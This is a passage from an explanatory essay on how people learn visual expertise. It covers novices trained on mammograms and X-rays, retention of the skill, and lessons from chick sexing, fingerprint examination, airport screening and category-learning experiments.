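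There is also reason to be cautious about the nine novices' score of 0.57 on test images with no visible lesion. Half of these images came from years before the cancer, and radiologists scored only about 0.2 on similar images. Radiologists might be expected to score about 0.4 on such an even mixture, so the novices would have outperformed them. The novices averaged 0.43 over all abnormal images, so they must have done worse on the images with lesions, taken together, than on those without.

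The novices may have been responding to something other than cancer. The earlier images came from a different collection than all the others, including the normal ones. If the scanners or processing gave them a recognisable look, novices could have learned to call that look abnormal. Raat and colleagues analysed the earlier images and the opposite-breast images as one category, so we can't tell from their results whether the novices improved on both. The opposite-breast images came from the same collection as the normal ones, so they would be the fairer test.

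The training may have been too short for a signal this weak. By the averaging learner's formula, reaching 90% of a maximum d' of 0.21 takes about 3,900 images per category, even if only 20 features are involved. For a maximum d' of 0.59, it takes about 490. The novices saw about 1,900 images with no visible lesion across both categories. The American radiologists in the 2019 study had read an average of about 4,100 cases in the previous year alone. These comparisons are rough because 0.21 is the d' that radiologists achieve, and the images may contain a stronger signal.

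### People and neural networks

Raat and colleagues also tested their mammograms on a neural network for detecting breast cancer that Wu and colleagues had published in 2019. One version looked only at the whole image. The other also used heat maps from a second network, which had rated small patches for signs of cancer. On the test images with no visible lesion, the whole-image version had an AUC of 0.505, about chance, and the heat-map version had an AUC of 0.683.

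Raat and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that neural networks do not yet match people on these images. The learners' d' of 0.57 is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66, slightly below the heat-map version's, and it comes from nine people picked because they had improved. The network's scores also have a margin of error of about 0.09. On the much larger set of training images, the two versions scored 0.582 and 0.598, so both picked up a little of the signal.

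After training, the learners' ratings agreed more with the network's. The correlation with the heat-map version rose from 0.20 to 0.32 over the whole test, which included visible cancers. It fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among the non-learners. The learners may have begun to use some of the same information as the network, but the groups were small, so the change could also reflect who was paying attention.

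The network is several years old, and its designers built it to find existing cancers rather than predict future ones. Newer systems do pick up something in early images. A Swedish team tested three commercial detection systems on nearly 89,000 mammograms from more than 31,000 women, according to ICT&health's *AI spots breast cancer signs years before diagnosis* (2026). One of the researchers says in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* that AI can detect signs of about 20% of cancers around six years before diagnosis.

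How impressive 20% is depends on how many healthy women the systems would flag at the same threshold. A high score may also come from a faint sign in one place that the original readers missed, like the signs visible in hindsight in Brennan's images, rather than from a global signal. A trainer could mark such a sign with an arrow.

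## Does the skill carry over to new images, and does it last?

Novices who train on medical images carry their skill over to new images of hips, skin lesions and tissue. Johnston's students also kept theirs when CT slices appeared in an orientation they had not practised. By contrast, practice on simple laboratory patterns often helps only at the practised tilt or position.

Learning to tell complex objects apart seems to carry over more widely than learning to judge simple features. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Profiles of visual perceptual learning in feature space*, trained some people to judge the tilt of a striped patch and others to judge the angle from which they saw a face. For faces, the benefit shrank gradually as the view moved away from the practised one, and the pattern was the same a month later.

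Variety in the practice images is probably another reason. In a typical laboratory experiment the same pattern appears hundreds or thousands of times, so a learner can rely on any of its details, including its position on the screen. In a stack of X-rays the ribs, the exposure and the patient's build all change, and only the signs of disease stay roughly constant. When medical images repeat, people memorise incidental details, as the novices in the lung-tumour study did.

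*Perceptual learning of the detection of features in X-ray images* (Sowden, Davies and Roling, 2000) reports an experiment that falls between the two kinds. Novices searched 60 mammograms for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of breast cancer. They clicked where they thought the cluster was and learned whether they were right. They went through the set three times a day for four days. Half the novices saw ordinary mammograms and half saw negatives, with light and dark swapped. They improved over the four days. On the fifth day everyone saw the same 60 images with the contrast reversed from what they had trained on. They did worse than on the fourth day but better than on the first.

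The loss suggests that part of the learning was tied to whether the specks were lighter or darker than the background. That would fit a change in early visual processing, where *Acquiring skill at medical image inspection* (Sowden, Davies and colleagues, 1997) had placed this kind of learning. The learning that survived the reversal is harder to interpret, because swapping light and dark leaves every speck in the same place. Someone who remembered that the cluster in a particular breast was near the top would still find it. Sha and colleagues point out that the experiment included no new images, so it cannot separate a general skill from memory of the 60 pictures.

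The skill carries over to new images of the same kind, but not to looking for things in general. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding the character Waldo in crowded children's drawings. In another, doctors with very different amounts of radiology experience did equally well at finding hospitals on a map and at picking out an odd shape from a group.

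### Images from another hospital

The "new" images usually come from the same source as the training images. Sha and colleagues took all their X-rays from one Japanese database. Hegdé used one public collection of mammograms, which has two views of each breast. He set aside 48 test images at random but does not mention keeping the other views of those breasts out of training, so learners may have practised on some of them. None of these experiments tested people on images from a different hospital, where the scanners, image processing and patients may all differ.

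Such a change could harm performance in two ways. Suppose a learner has a d' of 1.35, the standard Hegdé set, with 75% hits and 25% false alarms. A second hospital's scanner makes every breast look slightly more suspicious, raising the evidence by half a standard deviation. The learner's d' is still 1.35, but the hit rate rises to 88% and the false-alarm rate to 43%. Feedback on a modest number of local cases might be enough to correct this, because the learner only has to move the cut-off.

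The damage is worse if the learner relies on a cue that exists only in the first collection, such as a look that one scanner gives to images of sick patients. Then d' itself falls, and the learner has to start again with better examples. A test on images from a second hospital would distinguish the two cases if the researchers reported d' as well as accuracy.

### Months later

The best evidence on forgetting comes from a randomised trial that Boutis, Pecaric and colleagues published in 2019. They gave 106 medical trainees a course of 80 X-rays of children's elbows and a 20-case test. According to the trial's registry entry, the Hospital for Sick Children's *Learning Retention in Radiograph Interpretation*, they chose elbows because doctors see these X-rays often enough for mistakes to matter, but not often enough to keep up their skill through ordinary work.

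One group of 42 trainees then had no tests for 12 months. Three other groups, of 20 to 22 people each, took a 20-case test every two months. One of these groups got no feedback on the tests, another got it at six months, and the third got it at two, six and ten months.

After a year, the untested group had lost 8.1% relative to the others. The tested groups had no measurable loss (their average change was +0.8%), and feedback made no detectable difference. With about 20 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from feedback. Part of the 8.1% may reflect the tested groups' familiarity with the tests. Trainees' later skill varied predictably with their starting scores and learning rates, so a program could in principle schedule refreshers for each person.

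Tests without feedback may preserve a skill because of the testing effect, the finding that recalling something strengthens the memory more than restudying it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of the effect in medicine, describes the evidence as robust and reports that being tested on some material can also help people retain related material. A trainee deciding whether an elbow is broken must recall what a break looks like, even if nobody marks the answer.

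Frank, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioral training protocol using visual perceptual learning*, describe an experiment in which location feedback seemed to determine whether a skill lasted. College-age novices searched mammograms for one of two signs of breast cancer, either a cluster of calcium specks or architectural distortion, in which lines of tissue converge on a point like the spokes of a wheel. They trained for three sessions of 50 trials. Each trial showed a new image, usually a normal one. To score a hit, they had to report the lesion and click inside it.

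The numbers below are averages per 40-trial test for the people who received location feedback, 12 for each sign.

| | Hits before | Hits after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium specks | 2.83 | 4.58 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| Architectural distortion | 1.92 | 4.33 | 6.00 | 2.08 |

Hits rose while false alarms fell, so a change in caution cannot explain the result. Nine people from each group came back six months later and judged new images. Those who had learned to spot the specks showed no measurable loss. Those who had learned to spot the distortions had lost some of their gain but were still clearly better than before training.

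Other groups received only right/wrong feedback, or none. Frank (2020), in *Visual perceptual learning of mammographic lesions*, reports that right/wrong feedback taught people to see the specks but not the distortions, and Frank and colleagues found that even the gain on specks did not last without location feedback. These results suggest that a machine-found concept may be hard to teach if nobody can mark its location, but there are other possible explanations. The people who got location feedback also saw each mammogram again after answering, unlike the right/wrong group, so the second look may have helped as much as the circle around the lesion.

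The groups may also have differed in effort. At the six-month test, people who had trained on specks with right/wrong feedback took about 7 seconds per image, and those who had trained with location feedback took about 17, so some of the apparent forgetting could be due to haste. The feedback may have caused this difference in pace, since Pauli and Sowden (1997), in *Role of feedback in learning of screening mammography*, found that feedback with information about the target improved accuracy more and also seemed to make people search longer.

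Everyone in Frank's experiment reviewed the instruction slides before the six-month test, so it measured what people could do after a short reminder of the signs. Still, it is striking that so much skill remained from only 150 practice images. Frank and colleagues also recommend leaving at least one night's sleep between sessions, and preferably two or three days, because improvement often appears after sleep.

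A much smaller study by Zhu, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual training*, retested eight first-year residents after 87 days. Their scores were lower, but not significantly. With only eight people, this is weak evidence of how much they had forgotten.

The table compares these results with the delayed tests from earlier studies.

| Skill | Practice | Interval | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
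| Melanoma photographs | at least 640 trials | 1 week | d' of 1.57, down from 1.71 |
| First impressions of mammograms | about 6,470 trials | 7–10 days | d' of 0.26, down from 0.38 and level with the start |
| Calcium specks | 150 trials | 6 months | no measurable loss |
| Architectural distortion | 150 trials | 6 months | part of the gain |
| Types of skin lesion | about 121 trials | 1 year | about half the gain |
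| Children's elbow X-rays | 80 cases | 1 year | 8.1% below people who took regular tests |

Neither the time since training nor the amount of practice predicts well how much skill is lost. Skill with strong signs that a person can find and name lasted for months after a short course, while skill with the weak global signal faded within days of a long one. Raat and colleagues suggest that such learning may be a case of "use it or lose it", and that much longer exposure might make it last. The rows also differ in whether learners can describe what they are looking for, and those who can are able to remind themselves of it.

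### The share of abnormal cases

Practice also teaches people how often to expect disease. Martin Pusic, who fitted the learning curves for ankle X-rays, found in 2012 that changing the share of abnormal cases in training changes the share of abnormal films that learners later catch. This matters because many films in ordinary practice are normal, while teaching collections are mostly abnormal, as Boutis, Cano and colleagues point out in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (2016).

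The bell-curve model shows how large the effect could be. Measured from the peak of the curve for normal images, the cut-off that gives the most correct answers is

c = d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d'

where p is the share of abnormal images. Suppose two learners both reach a d' of 1.5, one on a set with 30% abnormal images and the other on a set with 70%, and each settles on the best cut-off for that set. They then read 1,000 films, of which 100 are abnormal, without changing their cut-offs.

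| Abnormal share in training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Abnormal films caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 9% | 57 | 85 |
| 70% | 91% | 43% | 91 | 384 |

The learners are equally skilled, but one misses 43 abnormal films and the other raises more than four times as many false alarms. Real learners may move their cut-offs less than this.

Training on the low share of abnormal images seen in practice would avoid the problem but slow learning. For the averaging learner, the number of images needed is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of abnormal images. A set with 10% abnormal images must therefore be 2.8 times as large as an evenly divided one, while a set with 30% must be only 19% larger. A sensible course might start with a nearly even mixture and finish with a realistic one, so that learners could adjust their cut-offs once they could tell normal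 from abnormal images.

### Learning, or attention taken from other findings

Someone who has just practised spotting one abnormality may find more of it by neglecting everything else on the X-ray. Soham Banerjee, who also worked on the retention study of eight residents, and colleagues tested this in 2020. They gave physician assistant students two sets of chest X-rays and asked whether a catheter (a tube placed in a large vein near the heart) was in the right position and whether the heart was enlarged. Between the two sets, one group had perceptual training on catheters and the other had none.

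The trained students and the others improved by similar amounts at judging the heart. If the training had worked by diverting attention to the catheter, the trained students should have improved less on the heart than the others, or got worse. Banerjee and colleagues therefore concluded that the gains from training came from learning rather than from a shift in attention.

This is reassuring but limited, because the students knew they would have to judge the heart, which is also one of the largest things in the picture. The greater risk is missing findings that nobody has asked about. Waite and colleagues note that expert radiologists look mainly at areas they know from experience to be relevant, which is efficient but can lead them to overlook the unexpected. The paper also describes satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality fails to notice a second. A harder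 test would add a few unannounced abnormalities to the films and compare how many the trained and untrained readers missed.

### The cost of upkeep

In the elbow trial, 20 test cases every two months, or ten a month, prevented any measurable loss of skill for a year. This is the only direct figure for how much practice maintains the ability to recognize one visible sign. Trainee surgeons reading children's X-rays took about 15 seconds per case, and at that speed the practice would take two and a half minutes a month. The trial did not test a lighter schedule, so fewer cases might also be enough. People who had learned to see calcium specks kept the skill for six months without practice.

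Even so, the upkeep takes more cases than the original course. The five tests between the end of training and the final test add up to 100 cases, compared with 80 in the course. Repeating the course once a year would take fewer cases, but readers would be below their best for much of the year.

Nobody has tested how often people need to practice to keep their ability to detect a weak global signal. The American radiologists who detected early signs of cancer had read about 340 cases a month, but they did so as part of their job, so we can infer little from this about the minimum practice needed. The novices' small gain had disappeared after seven to ten days, so a first trial would have to test sessions less than a week apart.

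## What does training in other expert trades show?

Hatcheries, fingerprint units and airports also train people to tell apart things that look alike to a beginner. In some of these trades, the right answer can be established with more certainty than in medicine. Their results also help trainers decide whether to show more cases or explain what to look for when learners are slow to improve.

### Sorting chicks

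Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money to feed them, but the males do not grow combs for about a month. In the late 1920s, a method of telling the sex of day-old chicks came out of Japan. A chick sexer gently squeezes open the vent under the bird's tail and looks for about half a second at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers with an average of 24 years' experience. They had learned by sorting live birds, which experts then checked. They estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and about three years to reach their best performance, which averaged 99.4% at 960 birds an hour. They sorted roughly a million birds a year, so reaching 95% may have taken up to 200,000 birds. These estimates are from memory, but hatcheries kept careful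 records because they paid by accuracy. If sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs.

The pay explains why sexers kept improving after the first few months. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for every correct bird and deducted 35 cents for every mistake. At 1,000 birds an hour, a sexer who was 95% accurate would have lost $8 an hour. At 98% the same sexer would have earned $2.80, and at 99.4%, $7.84.

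According to Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, expert chick sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Biederman had studied a published page of 18 labelled pictures on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference between males and females. He and Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each picture. In the circled areas, the males' beads bulged outwards and the females' were flat or hollow. Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy".

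Biederman and Shiffrar wrote an instruction sheet for sexing chicks that took about a minute to read. It explained how to find the bead in a chick's vent, and said that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's looks flat or like an upside-down pine tree. Novices sorted 60.5% of 18 pictures correctly before reading the sheet and 84% afterwards. Sixteen other novices, who took the test twice without the sheet, scored 59.0% and then 54.1%. Five professionals scored 72%. Assuming no bias towards either answer, the sheet raised the novices' d' from about 0.5 to 2.0, compared with about 1.2 for the professionals. The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

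A skill that people thought took years to learn therefore contained a rule that a beginner could use within a minute. But the experiment compared the rule only with no teaching, so we don't know how well novices would have done after a minute or an hour of studying labelled examples. The novices with the sheet and those without it came from different universities. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested the rule on the same 18 pictures in which they had found it, which probably made it look more effective than it is.

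Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that the novices could have matched the professionals in a hatchery, where they would have had to handle the chicks and decide in half a second. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had worked from pictures before. With a live chick, they can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. All five professionals misjudged one female whose bead looked round because it pointed at the camera.

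The rule is also not enough to reach 99%. After adjusting for how common each type of bead is, Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that the instructed novices would get 89.8% of an ordinary flock right. The professionals spent much of their later training learning the exceptions, one type at a time. One kind of male in the pictures makes up 0.58% of males, so a trainee sees one in about every 350 chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that trainees would learn the rare types much faster from an album of them.

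### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners decide whether a smudged print from a crime scene and a clean print on file came from the same finger. Experimenters can be certain of the right answer if they know whose fingers left the prints. Examiners consistently outperform novices, but the psychology of their skill is not well understood (Corbett et al., 2024). In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) found that examiners could still match prints accurately when the images contained less information or when they had little time to reason. Thompson and Tangen conclude that much of the skill is not deliberate analysis, although formal training and court testimony present it as deliberate.

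For *The emergence of perceptual expertise with fingerprints over time* (Searston and Tangen, 2017), 24 new trainees took four tests every three months during their first year in a fingerprint unit. They improved on all four, mostly in the first three months. The supplementary analyses, *The Emergence of Perceptual Expertise*, include one group's scores at spotting the odd print in an array:

| Months in the unit | Correct |
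|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% |
| 3 | 85.8% |
| 6 | 87.3% |
| 9 | 86.8% |
| 12 | 88.0% |

Trainees gained 25 of the 27 points in the first quarter. The later changes were small compared with the differences between trainees, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Scores levelled off on a search test, but the trainees may have kept improving at the harder job of matching prints. Some of the early gain may also have come from getting used to the test, although the same trainees improved less at a similar search among upside-down faces.

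Searston and Tangen (2017) found that fingerprint expertise carries over to new tasks with fingerprints but not to other classes of image. Radiologists showed the same limit when they searched for Waldo.

Other researchers have tested whether verbal instruction can improve on what people learn from experience. Information theory predicts that rare features are the most useful for matching fingerprints. Two prints that share an ordinary fork in a ridge could easily come from different people, but two that share a "lake", where a ridge splits and rejoins, probably come from the same person. The researchers wrote a five-and-a-half-minute lesson on this and tested it in three experiments with 551 people.

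In the largest experiment, with 348 novices, the lesson raised d' by about 0.2, from about 0.8. People who had a lesson on resolving conflicts showed no change in d'. The gain was similar in the first experiment, but the groups had started at different levels. In the third, novices did not improve. Working examiners had a d' of about 3, so a gain of 0.2 is less than a tenth of the gap between them and novices.

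The 52 examiners, who had an average of 13 years' experience, also improved, from a d' of 3.03 to 3.30, and recognised about four more of every 100 matching pairs. No examiners went without a lesson, but practice with the test is an unlikely explanation, because a lesson on rare features in faces did not significantly raise their d'. These examiners are the clearest case in any of the trades of people who had probably stopped improving much on their own and then improved when told what to look for.

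Telling people which features to look for helps only if those features are the right ones. Novices who spent six minutes learning to compare ears, scars and moles got better at matching photographs of unfamiliar faces by 6%, about half the advantage of professional face examiners. But police officers who took a three-day course in the 1970s, in which they discussed and labelled distinctive facial features, did no better afterwards than officers who had not taken it.

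### Luggage on X-ray

Airport screeners look for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items in X-ray images of bags. Part of their training is learning how these items look on an X-ray, since few people have seen a bomb that way. The right answer for each training image is known because whoever makes the image decides whether the bag contains a threat. Some airports also use software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.

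*Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* describes 97 screeners at a European airport who used an adaptive training program for about eight months, with a goal of at least one 20-minute session a week, or about 12 hours in all. Their scores on a detection test, taken at the start, middle and end, rose substantially. Schwaninger and Hofer also report that adaptive training greatly increased detection and shortened response times.

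The largest body of evidence covers 5,717 screeners who trained for varying amounts of time and took a test every year for four years. Training was associated with strong improvement on all four kinds of item. Screeners who trained more may have been more motivated, but the researchers also found the improvement when they followed the same people over time.

Training seems to help less when the difficulty comes from how the bag is packed. A knife is harder to see end-on, behind a laptop or in a tightly packed suitcase. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) write in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* that training only partly improves people's ability to cope with viewpoint, overlap and clutter, and that this ability depends more on the individual. They therefore propose testing applicants for it with 256 X-ray images of bags, half of which contain a gun or a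 knife. Their argument is consistent with the novices' failure on the faintest lung tumours.

None of these studies compared practice against a verbal rule. Much of what screeners learn is how particular objects look, and pictures are probably the natural way to teach that.

### Birds and the level of detail in the labels

*The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise* (Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg, 2005) tested whether people learn a fine distinction just by seeing many examples. Students trained for six days on photographs of ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird, such as herons and egrets. Half learned the owls by species but only had to recognise the wading birds as "wading bird", and the other half did the reverse. Everyone saw the two families equally often. The labels came from field guides and bird websites, so they reflected expert judgement.

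Before and after training, students saw two photographs for 0.15 seconds each and said whether the birds belonged to the same species. The table averages the results for owls and wading birds.

| Test after training | d' if learned by species | d' if learned by family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs used in training | 4.13 | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| New photographs of the same species | 2.59 | 1.85 | 0.74 |
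| Species not in the training | 2.07 | 1.77 | 0.30 |

Students learned little from seeing the birds without having to tell the species apart. Their d' on the practice photographs rose from 1.66 to 2.21, compared with 1.87 to 4.13 for birds they had learned by species. Similarly, radiologists may have seen thousands of images that differ in a machine-found concept without ever having had a reason to sort by it.

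The benefit of species training shrank by about 60% on new photographs and by about 85% on new species. The benefit on new species was statistically reliable for wading birds (2.24 against 1.87) but not for owls (1.90 against 1.67). These averages cover only the better learners, because Tanaka and colleagues dropped seven of the 28 students after the first day for failing to learn six species.

Teaching people fine categories need not make them worse at learning broad ones. In *Learning hierarchically organized science categories*, Nosofsky et al. taught students both the broad types of rocks and their subtypes. These students classified the broad types as well as students who had practised only those, and they knew far more about the subtypes.

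### Rocks and the link between words and images

Classifying rocks is a harder test of verbal teaching than sexing chicks, because rock types rarely differ in one clear respect. In *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning*, Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky describe rock types as combinations of many complex features, often with fuzzy boundaries between types.

*Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category* (2019) reports three experiments. In the first, some learners saw a rock with its name, and others also saw a caption describing its distinguishing features. The caption did not help. The other two experiments linked the same descriptions to the parts of the rock they referred to, and learners classified new rocks better, immediately and two days later. With the caption alone, learners had to work out which part of the image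 each phrase described, which may be as hard as learning the category.

*The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning* reviews the evidence on using descriptions to teach rock types and finds it mixed and inconclusive. Descriptions can draw attention to the features that separate two types, but they may also lead learners to neglect features that nobody mentioned. Learners may similarly neglect features of a machine-found concept if someone describes only part of what the model uses.

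The choice of examples matters too. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, found that training on a small set of rocks carried over less well to new ones. Their predictions came from an exemplar model, in which people classify a new object by comparing it with the examples they remember. In a simple version, the chance of choosing category A for object x is

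P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

where S_A is the total similarity of x to the remembered examples of A, and S_B is the same for B. The similarity of two objects is e^(−distance), so it falls quickly as they become more different.

A small set of training examples fails when it leaves gaps that new cases fall into. Suppose that rocks vary only in grain size, and a learner has seen one A rock at 0 on a scale and one B rock at 5. A new A rock at 3 has a similarity of 0.05 to the A rock and 0.14 to the B rock, so the learner chooses A only 27% of the time. If the learner has also seen an A rock at 2.5, the new rock's total similarity to the A rocks rises to 0.66, and the learner chooses A 83% of the time.

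By contrast, repeating a modest set of hip or lung X-rays taught people nearly as much as showing new ones. This may be because rock types vary more than fractures do. Kellman's view that experts do not rely on remembered examples also does not fit well with the exemplar model, which made several successful predictions about rocks, or with chick sexers' reports that they match birds to "types". People may rely on remembered examples most when no general feature covers every case.

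Training on photographs of rocks gave people an initial advantage when they had to classify real samples.

### Words, marks or more cases

| Trade | Source of the right answer | Practice | Where learners ended | Effect of naming or marking the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks | Dissection, for doubtful birds | About 3 years to peak | 99.4% correct on live birds | 60.5% to 84% on pictures in about a minute |
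| Fingerprints | Known fingers | 1 year in a unit | 88% at finding the odd print, nearly flat after 3 months | d' up by about 0.2 for novices in two of three experiments and by 0.27 for examiners |
| Luggage | The makers of the images | About 12 hours over 8 months | Large gains, but clutter still a difficulty | No test |
| Birds | Field guides and websites | 6 days | d' of 2.59 on new photographs | No test |
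| Rocks | Geological classification | Laboratory sessions | Better on new rocks after more varied examples | None from captions, a gain from marked features |

Naming or marking the distinguishing feature helped in all three trades where researchers tried it, but only the fingerprint examiners had plausibly reached a plateau first. The chick and rock experiments show that verbal instruction can help beginners learn faster, but not that it helps people who have reached a plateau. None of these studies trained people until they stopped improving and then taught the rule to a randomly chosen half.

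There is also good evidence that practising on more cases helps when there is no simple rule to teach. Screeners kept improving for months by practising on images. Chick sexers went from 95% to over 99% accuracy by learning exceptions to the rule. More cases helped the trainees less in their search for odd fingerprints, which improved by about two points after nine further months in the unit.

Biederman and Shiffrar propose that the features worth naming are those that look the same from almost any angle and that people judge quickly and accurately, such as whether a shape is convex or concave, or straight or curved. People are slow and inaccurate at judging how long or how strongly curved a shape is, and these properties also appear to change with the viewpoint. In one of their examples, a reader can sort seven tanks with one rule. Tanks whose turrets have a completely rounded rear are from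 the Warsaw Pact, and the others are from NATO.

The theory fits the results for chicks, and it could explain why naming the signs of a fatty liver, which vary by degree, did not help novices. It fits the fingerprint lesson less well, because a lake in a ridge is as clear a shape as a bulge, yet the lesson raised novices' scores only slightly. One reason may be that a lake is useful only in the minority of pairs that contain one, whereas every chick has a bead. If so, naming a feature would help most when the feature differs in kind, is easy to find and is present in most cases.

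Carlson's circles also suggest a simple method for a trainer who has labeled images but no rule for telling them apart. Once a few people have learned the distinction from the images alone, the trainer can ask them to mark where they look. The trainer can then search those areas for an easily described difference and test the description on new learners and new images.

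## Which visual distinctions do people fail to learn?

Sometimes nobody learns a distinction, so there are no successful learners to ask where they look. The remedy then depends on why people fail. The early stages of vision may lose the difference, in which case practice won't help but changing the display may. People may see every relevant feature without discovering how the features combine, and then a hint might help more than further cases. Or the signal may be so weak that learners never see enough cases to pick it up. All three problems produce scores near chance, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

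### Differences that the eye discards

Vision scientists use the term metamers for images that differ physically but look identical. The classic examples are colours. As *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* recounts, Isaac Newton noted that a mixture of wavelengths can look the same as a single wavelength. The eye's three types of cone, the cells that respond to colour, reduce the whole spectrum of a light to three numbers. No amount of practice can teach people to tell apart two lights that produce the same three numbers, because the difference is lost before any signal reaches the brain.

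People lose more visual information away from the centre of gaze. Freeman and Simoncelli generated images that differed in detail but produced the same average responses in a model of mid-level visual cortex. The model averaged over regions about half as wide as their distance from the centre of gaze, or about 5 degrees wide at 10 degrees out. People could not tell these images apart. But Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* that the content of the image matters more than any fixed rule about distance from the centre of gaze, so such a rule can't predict which details of an X-ray a reader will miss at a glance. A reader who knows where to look can recover the lost detail by looking directly at it.

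Some textures are hard to tell apart even when people look straight at them. In 1981 the vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed that people notice a difference between textures at a glance only if they contain different amounts of simple elements, such as blobs of a particular width and tilt. According to *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition*, he thought people could see differences in how these elements relate to each other only by examining the textures closely.

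Researchers now test this with grids of black and white squares, in which they can vary one statistic at a time. The one-point statistic is the share of white squares. A two-point statistic measures how often neighbouring squares match. A four-point statistic measures how often a two-by-two block contains an even number of white squares. In a random grid, half the blocks do. If every block does, any three squares in a block still look random, but together they determine the colour of the fourth.

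*Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding of natural scenes* reports on rats trained to detect these statistics. Rats trained on the one-point or two-point statistic did badly on the higher-order ones. Rats trained on the four-point statistic did as well on the two-point one as rats that had practised it from the start. The order of difficulty therefore did not depend on what the rats had practised, and it matches the order that the same research group had found in people. The researchers suggest that vision is most sensitive to the statistics that vary most in natural scenes. If so, people might struggle to see a disease that changes tissue in a way that ordinary scenes rarely vary.

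Practice does help when the visual system picks up a faint signal. In *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, Hussain and Bennett (2020) asked 84 people on two consecutive days whether a texture was present in a noisy image. Half of them switched to new textures on the second day. Both groups improved, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Everyone had practised on the first day, so some of the gain may be familiarity with the task, but people's detection limit was evidently not fixed.

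Changing the display can reveal a signal that people cannot learn to see through practice. Raat and colleagues showed novices mammograms in a format with 256 shades of grey. Mammography machines typically record at least 4,096, so about 16 recorded shades become one shade on the screen, and a difference smaller than that may not appear on it. Radiologists deal with this by stretching a narrow band of the recorded shades over the full range of the screen.

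A computer could also turn a difference in texture into a difference in colour. For example, it could count the even blocks in each part of a grid and colour the areas with the most of them red. People could then tell the textures apart without training. But someone has to know which statistic to compute, and the viewer would be reading the computer's measurement rather than seeing the texture.

### Rules that people do not discover

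People can also see every feature clearly and still miss the rule that connects them. In the standard experiment, from 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins taught people to sort eight objects into two categories of four. According to the lecture notes *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins*, the objects differed in size (large or small), color (black or white) and shape (triangle or square). The 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight reduce to six kinds of problem if it doesn't matter which feature plays which part.

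The table shows four of the six, from easiest to hardest. The last column gives the number of features in the shortest rule, counting repeats.

| Objects in category A | Features that matter | Mentions in the shortest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Black objects | 1 | 1 |
| Black squares and white triangles | 2 | 4 |
| Large black objects and small triangles | 3 | 4 |
| Objects with an odd number of the properties "large", "black" and "triangular" | 3 | 10 |

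Problems with longer rules are generally harder to learn. In experiments on categories defined by three or four features, rule length explained between 37% and 98% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the family of problems. Even in this table, rule length doesn't fully predict difficulty, since the second and third rules are equally long but people learn the second more easily. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that complexity also affects how well people learn categories defined by two dimensions, including highly irregular ones.

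The last row is called the parity problem. Its category A contains four objects:

- the large black triangle (three of the properties)
- the large white square (one)
- the small black square (one)
- the small white triangle (one)

Category A has two large objects and two small ones, and so does category B, so size alone doesn't help predict an object's category. Neither does colour alone or shape alone. Pairs of features don't help either. For instance, there are two large black objects, one in each category. A learner needs all three features to know which category an object is in.

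The averaging learner described earlier, which compares the average image in each category, cannot learn parity from any number of examples, because the two averages are identical and leave it nothing to weight. A weighted sum chosen by some other method can do a little better. Calling an object A if it has fewer than two of the three properties gives the right answer for six of the eight objects, which is the most that any weighted sum with a single cut-off can get right.

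People can fail to learn a distinction even when the examples contain enough information to identify it. Suppose that an image has 20 yes-or-no features and that its label depends on whether an odd or even number of a particular three are present. There are 1,140 possible trios and two possible rules for each, which makes 2,280 candidates. A wrong candidate has a 50% chance of matching any one label, so after 20 labelled images the chance that even one wrong candidate still fits them all is about 1 in 460. A computer that checks every candidate would need about 20 images. A person can't check 2,280 rules, and the usual ways of narrowing the search fail because knowing one or two of the three features predicts the label no better than guessing.

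People eventually learn the 1961 version, because they can memorise eight objects. Memorising does not help with medical images, because each patient's image is new.

The order of difficulty in the table applies when people can attend to each feature separately. When the features are hard to separate, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, the second kind of problem becomes harder than the third. Features in a scan may often be hard to separate too.

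The four-point texture is also a parity problem, with four squares instead of three properties, yet rats could detect it. The pattern repeats all over the grid in blocks of adjacent squares. Early vision may therefore detect a parity pattern in a texture that people would struggle to find in separate features, such as heart size, rib tilt and the patient's age.

### Weighing several features together

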